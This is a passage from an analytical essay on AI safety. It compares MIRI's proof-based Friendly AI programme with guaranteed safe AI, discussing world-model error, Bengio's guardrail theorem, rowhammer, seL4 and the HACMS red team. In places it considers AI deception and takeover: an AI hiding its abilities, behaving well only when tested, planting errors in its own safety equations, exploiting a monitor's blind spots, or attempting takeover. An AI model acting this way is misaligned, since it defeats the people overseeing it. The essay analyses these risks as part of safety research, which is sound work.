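The obvious reply is that people can learn what they need from the many tries before the critical one. Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala gave an early version of this reply in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), a critique of the Singularity Institute. They expected teams using untidy, improvised methods to build general AI before anyone had finished a perfect theory of Friendliness, so they thought safety measures for untidy systems were worth having. They preferred a 40% chance of 40% safety to a 10% chance of complete safety, because the expected safety is 16% in the first case and 10% in the second. If AI improved slowly enough, researchers could also experiment on the early systems and even get their help with the safety problem. Fox and Sotala credit that approach to Ben Goertzel, who was building such a system, and Joel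 Pitt.

Yudkowsky replied that the 40% was an illusion. He had seen many plans whose inventors gave them a similar chance of working, but he thought they had none. In his view, only people who held themselves to a higher standard would think a design through far enough to discover that it was hopeless.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm, makes the strongest version of the gradualist case. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that there will be a first critical try, but rejects the idea that experiments and failures before then can teach people nothing about alignment. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. He argues that developers keep training an AI as its capability rises, so good behaviour has to survive many small steps rather than one leap from weak to superintelligent. An AI would also find it hard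 to hide most of its ability for long, because training rewards impressive results. And AI systems should be speeding up alignment research well before they could overpower anyone.

Christiano also answers the estimate that half the problems will appear after deception does. He argues that researchers can provoke and study deception in weak systems. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies anyway, so the later problems hardly matter. If they solve it, they can see the later problems as they arrive.

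Some people at AI companies plan on this basis. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes to catch and fix misaligned models even if nobody has solved alignment, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Carlsmith adds that a first critical try of the usual kind might never come, because no single AI will ever be able to take over if power stays widely enough spread and defences keep improving. He is less hopeful about groups of AIs acting together, since the defences against one superintelligent AI would probably consist largely of other superintelligent AIs.

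Yudkowsky now insists that he never denied the value of experiments, only that people will learn enough from them. In the discussion that followed, Sam Marks, one of his critics, agreed that each new level of capability brings some risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but expected work with weaker AIs to reduce that risk substantially. Marks and several others concluded that the dispute is about how much the lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and that Yudkowsky's historical analogies can't settle it. They seem to be right, since a great deal of preparation was not enough for Mars Observer but was enough for the Moon landing.

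Still, gradual progress helps mostly with faults that people can see. An AI's capability may rise smoothly while its chance of a successful takeover goes from negligible to excellent. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives the example of an AI with a 10% chance of success that tries anyway, perhaps because it expects stronger rivals later. Its failure would warn everyone, but an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a new situation. Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so events won't force them to solve it in time. He expects some of the largest questions to require careful reasoning more than feedback from experiments.

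That is a reason to do more than ordinary testing, but not necessarily to require proof. Kokotajlo suggests tests so realistic that an AI can't tell them from real situations, along with enough monitoring and redundancy to make a single failure survivable.

### Does a proof only move the first try?

A proof offers a way round the problem that a system may behave differently once it is no longer being tested. It covers everything the system might do in a model of the world, including what it would do when nobody is watching and it expects to win. But the proof depends on that world model and on a safety specification, and people have to get both right before the first critical try, without being able to test either on the catastrophe it should prevent.

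The town's certificate has this weakness, because its bound of 1.44% for the cautious controller assumes that the chance of a peak hour never exceeds 20%. If a cold snap raised that chance to 50%, the same formula would give 18.75%. The proof would still be correct, but the town would learn from a blackout that the range it assumed was too narrow.

The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954, which Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?*, is a real case of a model failing on first use. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, mainly because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium in the fuel would be inert. The fallout caused many deaths and gave more than a thousand people serious doses of radiation. Even a flawless proof would have given the wrong yield if it had relied on the designers' assumptions.

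The objection is sound, but moving the first try into a model still has some advantages. Unlike an AI, a set of equations can't behave well during a test and misbehave later, though an AI that helped to write the equations might leave an error in them on purpose. People can publish the model, argue about it for years and check parts of it in harmless situations before anything depends on it. The model also doesn't have to predict what a superintelligence will choose, as long as it allows for everything the system could do. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world that might be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

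Their plan also includes some protection against a bad model. Monitors would check for observations that contradict it, and a trusted backup could then take over and bring the system to a safe state. Operators could approve an AI for a limited period, after which it would have to pass verification again or shut down. These measures would make many modelling errors recoverable. They wouldn't help if the first contradictory observation were the catastrophe, or if the error disabled the backup. The faulty update to Viking 1 similarly cut off the lander's only source of corrections.

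### Why MIRI calls for a halt

Although Yudkowsky stresses the first critical try, he states in *AGI Ruin* that he isn't talking about "provable" alignment at all. He would accept a powerful AI that could do something decisive for humanity's safety and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. On the website for the 2025 book, the answer to *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* is no. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a proof is probably impossible in principle, because people might be wrong about how the real world works. Their example is an attack that changes a computer's memory without writing to it. They compare the current situation to a car heading for a cliff, where there is no point in discussing the seat belts. They approve of society taking justified risks, but think this risk is nowhere near small.

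Yudkowsky went further in 2026, writing that mathematics can't prove an AI safe even in principle, and that "we knew that from the start". This is fair about proofs of good outcomes, but less fair about proofs concerning an AI's goals. In its 2010 summary, the institute hoped to prove that an AI's goals would survive its changes to itself, which was a narrower aim than many of its critics supposed. Yudkowsky was still looking for "crisp approaches" to that problem in his 2013 reply to Fox and Sotala.

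The call for a halt rests on the first-critical-try argument and a very low opinion of current methods. According to Yudkowsky, good engineers succeed at difficult first tries partly because they refuse the ones they don't understand. An aerospace engineer wouldn't agree to make a contagious virus that stops ageing, however careful NASA's procedures are, because nobody has a good enough theory of how such a virus would work. He believes scientists understand ageing much better than what goes on inside a language model. If neither tests nor proofs can make the attempt reasonably safe, the remaining option is not to try. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, therefore presents not building superintelligence as the main way to avoid catastrophe.

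This is a change of emphasis from *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky wrote that even if all the powerful actors refused to build AGI, they would only buy time unless progress in both chips and algorithms stopped worldwide. Gradualists can also still object to the case for a halt. A review in Lawfare argues that the book's thesis depends on three questions it doesn't settle, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

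Tegmark reaches a similar policy without giving up on proof. In his 2023 talk, he proposed outlawing artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law forbids selling a drug with no bounds on how many people will suffer side effects. His rule amounts to a ban until someone can produce such bounds. A developer could end that ban with a good enough proof, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would still ask whether anyone understood the AI and the world well enough to rely on the proof.

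## How certain is the promised guarantee?

Tegmark's proposed law would require a developer to quantify the harm an AI might do, not to promise that it would do none. Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted proof for the narrower reason that small risks add up. Some critics thought the Friendly AI programme wanted a promise of no harm at all, which would have made the move from certainty to a bound the biggest difference between the two programmes.

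### What the older programme promised

Yudkowsky (2006) explained the reason in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008. His example is a computer chip with 155 million transistors, which its makers can't patch once it is finished. Engineers therefore prove the design correct, with a person choosing the lemmas and machines doing the rest. Yudkowsky valued this method because a formal proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as a short one. An AI that was good at choosing lemmas could check its own rewrites the same way, and might "remain knowably stable in its goals" after a great many of them. He offered this as one possibility and didn't work it out.

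Each step in an ordinary argument has its own small chance of being wrong, so a long enough argument almost certainly contains an error. The danger in a machine-checked proof comes from what all the steps share, such as a false axiom or a bug in the checker. According to the 2013 announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a paper on research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the point of proof was to avoid adding a new, independent chance of catastrophe with each self-modification, not to achieve "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling".

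To see how much this could help, suppose there is a 10% chance (a made-up figure) that the AI's axioms are wrong in a way that matters. If that is the only danger, the AI's goals have a 90% chance of surviving a million rewrites. If each rewrite instead carried an independent one-in-a-million risk, that chance would be only 37%.

MIRI put its position in the title of a 2013 article, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. The argument starts from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone with an efficient way to break his encryption scheme could also factor very large numbers, which people believe to be too hard. Cryptographers call such schemes "provably secure", but they can still fail in several ways:

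- Nobody has proved that factoring is hard.
- The formal requirement may leave out something an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that Rabin's scheme was much easier to break if the attacker could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Other attackers have broken schemes by measuring how much electricity a computer uses.
- The proof may be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a four-page security proof. Two years later another group easily broke it, and the proof turned out to contain an error.

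MIRI concluded that nobody could be completely sure they had specified friendliness correctly or reasoned about it without mistakes. It expected specification to be much harder than in cryptography, because defining friendliness involves philosophy. Its slogan for Friendly AI was "If we prove it correct, it might work", followed by the claim that it definitely wouldn't work without a proof.

The critics who took "provably friendly" literally were wrong about Yudkowsky's view, but his wording had invited the mistake. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Fox and Sotala described the institute's goal as "provably friendly AI" and contrasted "theoretical perfection" with stopgap safety measures. According to a footnote in MIRI's article, the staff tried to avoid the phrase, and the article's author could find no case of Yudkowsky using it. A reader then found several similar phrases,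 which MIRI added in October 2014. In 2008, for example, Yudkowsky had written of a "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining what he meant. He had been clearer on a mailing list in 2005, where he hoped for provably correct *rewrites* and observed that the axioms themselves might be inconsistent, since no one could prove otherwise.

### One in ten thousand

The newer programme does make a promise about outcomes. ARIA compares the guarantees it wants for AI with those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The sample specification in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the agency, which compares the AI with doing nothing, is as follows in slightly simplified notation:

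E_ω∼Ω [ ∃v : Harmed(v, AI, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one way all the unknowns might turn out, such as the demand in every hour and every equipment fault, and Ω gives the probability of each ω. For each ω, the world model runs twice, once with the AI in control and once with a controller that does nothing. The bracket equals 1 if at least one person v suffers harm in the first run but not in the second, and 0 otherwise. E averages the bracket over Ω, which gives the probability of at least one such victim.

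Both of the island town's controllers passed this test with zero probability of overloading the cable, but a faulty meter could change that. Suppose the meter occasionally reports a demand of 9 MW as 7 MW. The cautious controller then charges the batteries and raises the load to 11 MW, over the cable's limit. If this happens on one evening in 5,000, the probability of an overload is 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the controller fails the test.

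The controller fails even though it does far more good than harm. If the batteries sat idle, any peak hour would overload the cable, so the controller prevents an overload on at least a third of all evenings. The formula doesn't count these prevented overloads, like a rule for doctors that counts the patients a treatment injures but not those it cures. That may be a sensible standard for a powerful AI, but it is a choice, and it is stricter than requiring the AI to make people safer overall.

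In other ways, the formula is lax. It covers only whether there is at least one victim, so a broken wrist and the end of humanity count the same. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the "societal risk curve", which would help by setting a separate limit on how often accidents of each size may happen per year.

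The formula also doesn't specify a period of time or a number of users. If the limit applies to one evening, a controller that only just meets it has a 3.6% chance of harming someone over a year. If 10,000 towns each installed such a controller, and their failures were independent, the chance of harm in at least one town on the first evening would be 63%.

The comparison with doing nothing can also weaken over time. A town that trusts its batteries might connect so many new houses that the cable would overload every evening without the batteries. Hardly any blackout the AI caused would then count, because the same people would have lost power anyway. In the 2026 version of the thesis, Ammann still gives a bound relative to doing nothing as an example specification, but without a number.

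### When the model is wrong

The limit of 10⁻⁴ applies inside the world model. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues address the gap between the model and the world. Suppose a specification covers *n* steps, and at each step the model goes wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. The probabilities of being right at each step multiply, so the model is right at all *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A system proved to meet the specification in the model should then meet it in the real world with at least that probability.

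For a power grid, suppose that ε is one in a million.

| Number of steps | Time at one decision an hour | Time at one decision a second | Least probability that the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 14 months | under 3 hours | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 | about 114 years | under 12 days | 36.8% |

So the same ε is excellent for the island's hourly controller and poor for one that acts every second. The chance of avoiding a blackout may be higher than the last column shows, since a model can be wrong about something harmless. In the bottom row, the proof gives no assurance about the other 63.2%.

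Model error can easily be much larger than the bound in the proof. Suppose the proof limits the probability of harm over 10,000 steps to 10⁻⁴. With model error included, the real probability could be as high as 1%, about a hundred times the limit. To keep the model's contribution to another 10⁻⁴, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁸.

The value of ε is also unproven. The footnote says only that "we have reason to believe" in it. Establishing an ε of one in a million by observation, with 95% confidence, would take about three million hours (some 340 years) without a discrepancy on the island. An engineer could instead argue for a small ε on other grounds, for example the physics of the cable, but the final guarantee would be only as good as that argument.

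The same calculation produces the 36.8% in the older worry about a million self-modifications. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped that proofs would cut the risk at each step almost to zero. They worried less about errors in the AI's model of the outside world, because an AI whose tactic fails can update its model and try again. Dalrymple and colleagues can't count on a second try, and they can't make the world as predictable as a chip, but they can reduce *n* by approving a system for a limited period.

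But short periods help only if the town's engineers find errors in the model between approvals, or if monitors catch an error before it does damage. A hundred approvals of 10,000 steps each still come to a million steps, and 99.0% multiplied by itself a hundred times is again about 37%.

### A bound without knowing the true model

Bengio's guardrail, which goes by the most pessimistic of several theories, doesn't require anyone to know which theory is true. But some pessimistic theories are absurd, so he and his co-authors need a rule for which ones to keep. Their theorems, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, make four main assumptions:

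- One can list the possible theories, though the list may be infinite.
- The true theory is on the list, and its prior probability (the probability it has before any data) is above zero.
- The guardrail can calculate exactly how probable each theory is in the light of the data. This is the theory's posterior probability.
- Harm is a yes-or-no event, and every theory gives a probability for it.

The simpler theorem also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. The posterior probability of the true theory then approaches 1, and after some number of observations the guardrail never again underestimates the harm. But the theorem doesn't provide that number, so nobody could tell when the guardrail had become safe to use. An AI's own actions also change what it observes, so its data rarely come from an unchanging source.

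The more useful theorem doesn't need that assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory. For any small probability δ, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the probability of harm from any action.

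The proof relies on a fact about betting. In a fair game, a gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. Bengio and his co-authors show that 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory behaves like the gambler's money, in that it doesn't grow on average. So there is at most a one-in-20 chance that misleading data will ever push the true theory's posterior below a twentieth of its prior. Otherwise, the posterior stays above α, and the guardrail keeps the theory.

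In the three theories about the town, the chance of a peak hour is 10%, 15% or 20%. Suppose each theory has a prior of one third, and after some weeks their posteriors are 70%, 29% and 1%. For 95% confidence, α has to be just under 0.0167. The 20% theory is below that threshold, so the guardrail drops it and reports 1.2% for the thrifty controller, which is within the town's limit of 2%. For 99% confidence, α has to be just under 0.0033. The 20% theory now stays in, the figure rises to 2.72%, and the guardrail vetoes the same controller on the same data. Somebody therefore has to choose δ as well as the limit on harm, and the choice of δ can determine whether a controller is allowed.

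This bound has the advantage that δ covers the whole future at once. Unlike ε, δ doesn't build up with every step, because the bound depends on a single condition, that the true theory stays in the set. Yudkowsky valued machine-checked proofs for much the same reason. The harm that the guardrail permits still builds up. Bengio and his co-authors point out that an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of disaster, has a 93% chance of meeting one.

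The main drawback is excessive caution. If the designers start with a billion equally likely theories, 99% confidence requires α to be below 10⁻¹¹. Almost any theory that isn't flatly inconsistent with the data can then block an action.

Bengio and his co-authors tested the guardrails on a small simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, and a hidden string of ten bits determines the average reward for each, so there are 1,024 possible theories. The agent learns from its rewards and favours actions that it expects to yield high ones. But any reward above a certain threshold makes the machine explode and ends the game, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Each game lasts at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

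With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a simpler one that averages over all the theories. So the experiment gives no clear practical reason to prefer the guardrail backed by the theorem.

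The theorem also gives a guarantee here only when α is very small. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so α must be below that for any guarantee and below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence. At larger values, the guardrail still overestimated the danger much more often than the theorem required, but mostly for fairly safe actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

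Even this game was a favourable test, because the true theory was always on the list and the probabilities could be calculated exactly. If the true theory is not on the list, the posterior may concentrate on the closest available theories, which could still underestimate the chance of a rare disaster. In a realistic setting, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, as in Bengio's later Scientist AI design. The 2024 paper leaves six problems open, including how to correct for the network's errors. An agent might learn which harmful actions the network wrongly rates as safe, and the theorem does not protect against that.

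### Is a bound a weaker promise?

A bound is weaker than certainty because a system that satisfies a limit of 10⁻⁴ may still harm someone even when the model, the specification and the proof are all correct. The proof Yudkowsky hoped for would have made no such allowance, but it would have covered only the AI's motives, and an AI with perfect motives can still make a terrible mistake. The newer programme therefore promises more about outcomes, though not certainty.

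The bound is also only part of the risk. The real probability of serious harm could be as high as the sum of the proved bound, the chance that the model is wrong, the chance that the specification leaves out a harm that matters, and the chance of a fault in the proof or its checker. MIRI's 2013 warning about proofs covered the last two. A small, verified checker makes faulty proofs much less likely, and would probably have caught the mistake in the signature scheme, but it doesn't make the specification any more complete.

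This makes figures from the two programmes hard to compare. Yudkowsky's limit in *AGI Ruin*, a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, is 5,000 times Dalrymple's 10⁻⁴, but it was meant to cover every way in which people might have misunderstood the problem. The 10⁻⁴ leaves most of those out, so an AI could meet Dalrymple's limit and still fail Yudkowsky's.

A published bound at least gives people something specific to debate. Dalrymple offers 10⁻⁴ only as an illustration. In his 2024 plan, diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks, with formal bargaining methods to help reconcile their aims. They would then approve or reject each deployment, using the proved bounds to check that the expected benefits exceed the risks. Unlike a fixed limit, this test could allow a risk far above one in 10,000 if an AI might cure most cancers, and the people who bear the risk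 might not be the ones who benefit.

In 2026 Ammann treated the choice of acceptable risk as an open research problem, partly because nobody has full information about people's attitudes to risk. She hoped for specifications that are "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This is much like coherent extrapolated volition, which Dalrymple had wanted to leave for later. The newer programme needs it only for a limited set of rules and risk levels, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to define an AI's entire goal that way.

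## Can a proof about a model bind the physical world?

All the guarantees described so far hold within a mathematical model, whether of a chip, a power cable or a town's demand for electricity. The real machine and its surroundings may not match that model. Ben Goertzel raised this objection in 2010, before guaranteed safe AI was proposed, in an essay on the website of the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology. He had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute while it helped fund his AI project. He doubted that provably safe AI was feasible.

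Goertzel argued that a proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and somebody has to judge whether they are reasonable. Mathematical computers don't exist. Physical computers obey the laws of physics, and scientists' understanding of those laws seems to change radically from time to time, so a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant. Nor could a proof exclude aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they swoop down and eat everyone. (The aliens are outlandish, as Goertzel admitted, but no proof can rule out a danger that its model leaves out.)

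Yudkowsky mainly wanted proofs about an AI's changes to its own code, which need fewer assumptions than proofs about its effects on the world, but still need some. His institute based its hopes on computer chips being almost perfectly deterministic, but the rare exceptions can matter a great deal when somebody is trying to exploit them.

The failed security proofs that MIRI described in 2013 are a warning for safe AI. Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, also compared the two fields in the discussion of *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, a 2024 list of research proposals by Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro. Cryptographers still make such mistakes after decades of practice, and he expected AI researchers to have much less time. Proofs that an ordinary algorithm is correct seem to fail less often. Testing weeds out many bad algorithms before anyone tries to prove them correct,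 and "correct" is easier to define than "secure". Safety in AI is probably even harder to test and define than security in cryptography.

### How rowhammer defeats a correct proof

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the objection with rowhammer, an attack on ordinary computer memory. Suppose a program can write to memory cells 1 and 3 but not to cell 2, which holds something important. In the usual model of memory, writing to a cell changes only that cell. It follows from this rule that the program can't change cell 2, however many writes it makes, because every write goes to cell 1 or cell 3.

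In a real chip, each cell stores its bit as a small electric charge, and activity in one cell slightly disturbs its neighbours. A single write does no harm, but a program that writes to cells 1 and 3 rapidly enough can disturb cell 2 until its bit flips. The proof's rule about memory is false for that pattern of writes, even though the proof contains no mistake. In the discussion of *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, Omohundro notes that attackers can use such patterns to discover cryptographic keys, and have found ways around the existing fixes.

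The ideal memory is not a sound abstraction of the chip, because cell 2 can flip in the chip but not in the ideal memory. One could repair the model by letting a cell hold either value after 50,000 rapid writes to its neighbours (a made-up figure). The original theorem would no longer be provable, but one could still prove that cell 2 is safe from any program that never writes that fast. Omohundro similarly wants a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics, and tools that translate software into equivalent versions without the dangerous patterns.

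That would deal with rowhammer, but Omohundro recognises a more general difficulty. Engineers can treat a rare fault as random only if nobody can cause it on purpose. In his example, mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but these models fail if an enemy has tampered with the beam's manufacture. Similarly, a test of ordinary software might suggest that bits in neighbouring cells almost never flip, so a model error looks very unlikely at each step, but an attacker can cause that error at will.

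Rowhammer also exposes a gap in Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for proof. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement has a proof if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This is a good reason to distrust a system without a proof, but a system with one may still be insecure, because the axioms may be false of the actual machine, as the rule about memory was.

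### What verified systems have achieved

Verified software has nevertheless done well against skilled attackers. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Klein, Andronick and colleagues presented a machine-checked proof that its code always follows its specification, to their knowledge the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler.

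The original proof covered the C code and assumed that the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, was correct. The seL4 developers have since extended the proofs to the machine instructions themselves, so on some processors nobody has to trust the compiler. The proofs rule out whole classes of common bugs, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. But the developers are open about what they still assume. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* and related pages, they list:

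- the handwritten assembler, which mainly handles entry to and exit from the kernel;
- the code that starts the system;
- the code that manages the processor's caches and its record of where data sits in memory;
- the hardware, including devices that write to memory directly.

The developers review the low-level code by hand and think they could in principle verify it too. But a proof that assumes the memory hardware works correctly gives no protection against rowhammer, however carefully people have checked the kernel.

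DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried these methods on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to an unmanned helicopter, the Little Bird. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that a "Red Team" of professional penetration testers assessed both vehicles at the start. An ordinary quadcopter was easy to hack. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a demonstration in which hackers got in through an unpatched flaw in the camera software, overwrote the encryption keys protecting the quadcopter's link to the ground, and flew it back to their own base.

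The Red Team later had six weeks with the rebuilt Little Bird and more access to its network than real attackers could expect, but its attacks failed. Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, said the hackers could not disrupt the helicopter's operation at all, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

This is impressive, but the proofs covered only key parts of the software, and the hackers attacked by digital means. Nobody proved that the helicopter would stay in the air, or that it would survive someone tampering with its chips. The Red Team had found numerous vulnerabilities earlier in the programme, giving the developers a chance to fix them. The final result therefore owes something to testing as well as proof, and it reflects six weeks of attack by people, not by a superintelligence.

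### From a Mars lander to a virus

Andrew Dickson thinks we can learn little about the physical world from the success of verified software. His essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) is the most detailed recent version of the old objection. He gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs in its code would not make the software fail, but had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

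Dickson considers biology much harder still. He argues that precisely predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading research team simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require accurate starting data. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

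He concludes that people may at best get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour over short periods. He also thinks that if proofs about physical machines were even remotely practical, some would already exist, because they would be worth a lot of money. Omohundro accepts that their absence is some evidence that such proofs are difficult, but expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce.

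Dickson overstates what the newer programme promises. He says most of its advocates believe in guaranteed failure rates of 0%, but Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows for a bound on the probability of harm. One commenter on his essay called the simulated body a straw man, saying that the proposal was only to check narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain pathogens. But Dickson had some grounds for his reading. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a biochemical AI that refuses to synthesise any design unless it is "provably safe for humans".

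Omohundro has since explained that he meant a machine that provably can't make any sequence outside a list approved by a biosafety board. This would be much easier to prove, because the proof wouldn't involve biology. The board would instead have to get the biology right by ordinary scientific judgement.

### Allowing for more than can happen

Nora Ammann replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect, but thinks a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model also needs much less data about the starting conditions than Dickson's simulation would. She wants a "sound overapproximation", a model that includes everything that can happen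 and probably much that can't.

Ammann applies this to viruses. One would compare every protein a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model what happens when they meet within a tiny patch of membrane, instead of simulating a body. If none of the viral proteins could help the virus enter a cell, it could not infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, since they need to enter cells too.

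This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation would be enough, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson had mentioned another, in which someone uses a gene-editing tool to insert a sequence directly into human DNA. A sequence could also code for a poison that bacteria produce. Ammann admits that her wider plan, which adds a database of antibodies and a monitoring system, is beyond current capabilities.

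Overapproximation can also make it impossible to prove anything useful, if the model allows for too much. The island town's engineers would face this problem if they widened their range for the chance of a peak hour. With a range of 10% to 20%, the cautious controller's worst-case risk of an overload was 1.44%, within the limit of 2%. If the upper end rises to 30%, the risk becomes 4.59%. The risk exceeds the limit once the upper end passes about 22%, and no other controller can do better with the same batteries. The engineers therefore have very little room to widen the range, but it must still be wide enough to include the true chance.

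In complicated systems, the excess can grow quickly even if all the inputs are well understood. Omohundro gives an example in the discussion of *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*. Suppose a program computes x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a simple method that tracks only the range of each quantity doesn't account for both being the same x, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. Dividing the range of x into ten equal pieces shrinks the bound to between −0.1 and 0.1, but a program with six such inputs would need a million combinations of pieces. Better methods keep track of how quantities are related, and Omohundro expects AI provers to use them well. Another participant replied that the bounds become far too wide even for tiny neural networks on toy tasks. Omohundro's answer is to have the network write a simpler program and verify that instead.

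Ammann would also rely on defences outside the model, such as the monitors and trusted backup in the 2024 plan. In one arrangement, the verifier checks only the next couple of steps, to make sure that the backup could still bring the system to safety. This is much easier than proving that a clever controller is safe for a whole year, but the claim that the backup can recover also depends on the model.

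Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, has objected that monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too harsh, because a guarantee can be useful even if someone has to monitor the conditions it depends on. He makes a better point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he argues that a world model only moves the safety problem, since its makers must now convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what might go wrong.

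### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson points out that even a perfect model of a DNA synthesiser wouldn't establish that a given machine is the one the proof describes. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine that runs it at all. Dickson expects that any such guarantee would require intensive and continuous physical inspection.

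Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, which would show that a proof belongs to a specified system and that nobody has altered it. But a digital signature can't show that a chip's wiring matches its design, and she accepts that people would also have to trust the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that makes this difficult, in which somebody hides an extra capacitor, a part that stores charge, in a chip. Each time the chip runs a rare instruction, the capacitor charges a little, and eventually it opens a back door. Tegmark and Omohundro propose protected factories, hardware that is easier to inspect, and sensors that would detect tampering. They want proofs that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, but list this as an unsolved problem.

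### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism in 2024. They include uncertainty in the model and also offer two general arguments that the world is not too complex for their purposes.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue first that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which it could hardly do in a world too chaotic to model. So if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes all prediction hopeless. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, and can adjust it along the way, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome in advance. The AI's knowledge may also be in a neural network that nobody can interpret, a problem that Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect with accurate models of people. And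 an AI can do serious harm by accident, without understanding the world well.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, so if nobody can make a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. Every approach does rely on assumptions, but approaches differ in what they assume. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain decades before anyone could explain how. They had to assume that future patients would resemble past ones, but they didn't need a model of the body's chemistry. The best reply on behalf of guaranteed safe AI is that a system that recognises tests breaks the assumption that future cases will resemble past ones. Even so, the argument gives no reason to expect that anyone can make a good enough model. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that safety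 can't be ensured without one and conclude that nobody should build the AI.

Our incomplete knowledge of physics may be the smallest of the difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues think that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that unsolved questions such as quantum gravity are irrelevant to present AI systems. A specification could require the system to stay within those domains. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physics covers all everyday phenomena at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. This largely answers Goertzel's worry, since a new theory would still have to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed it.

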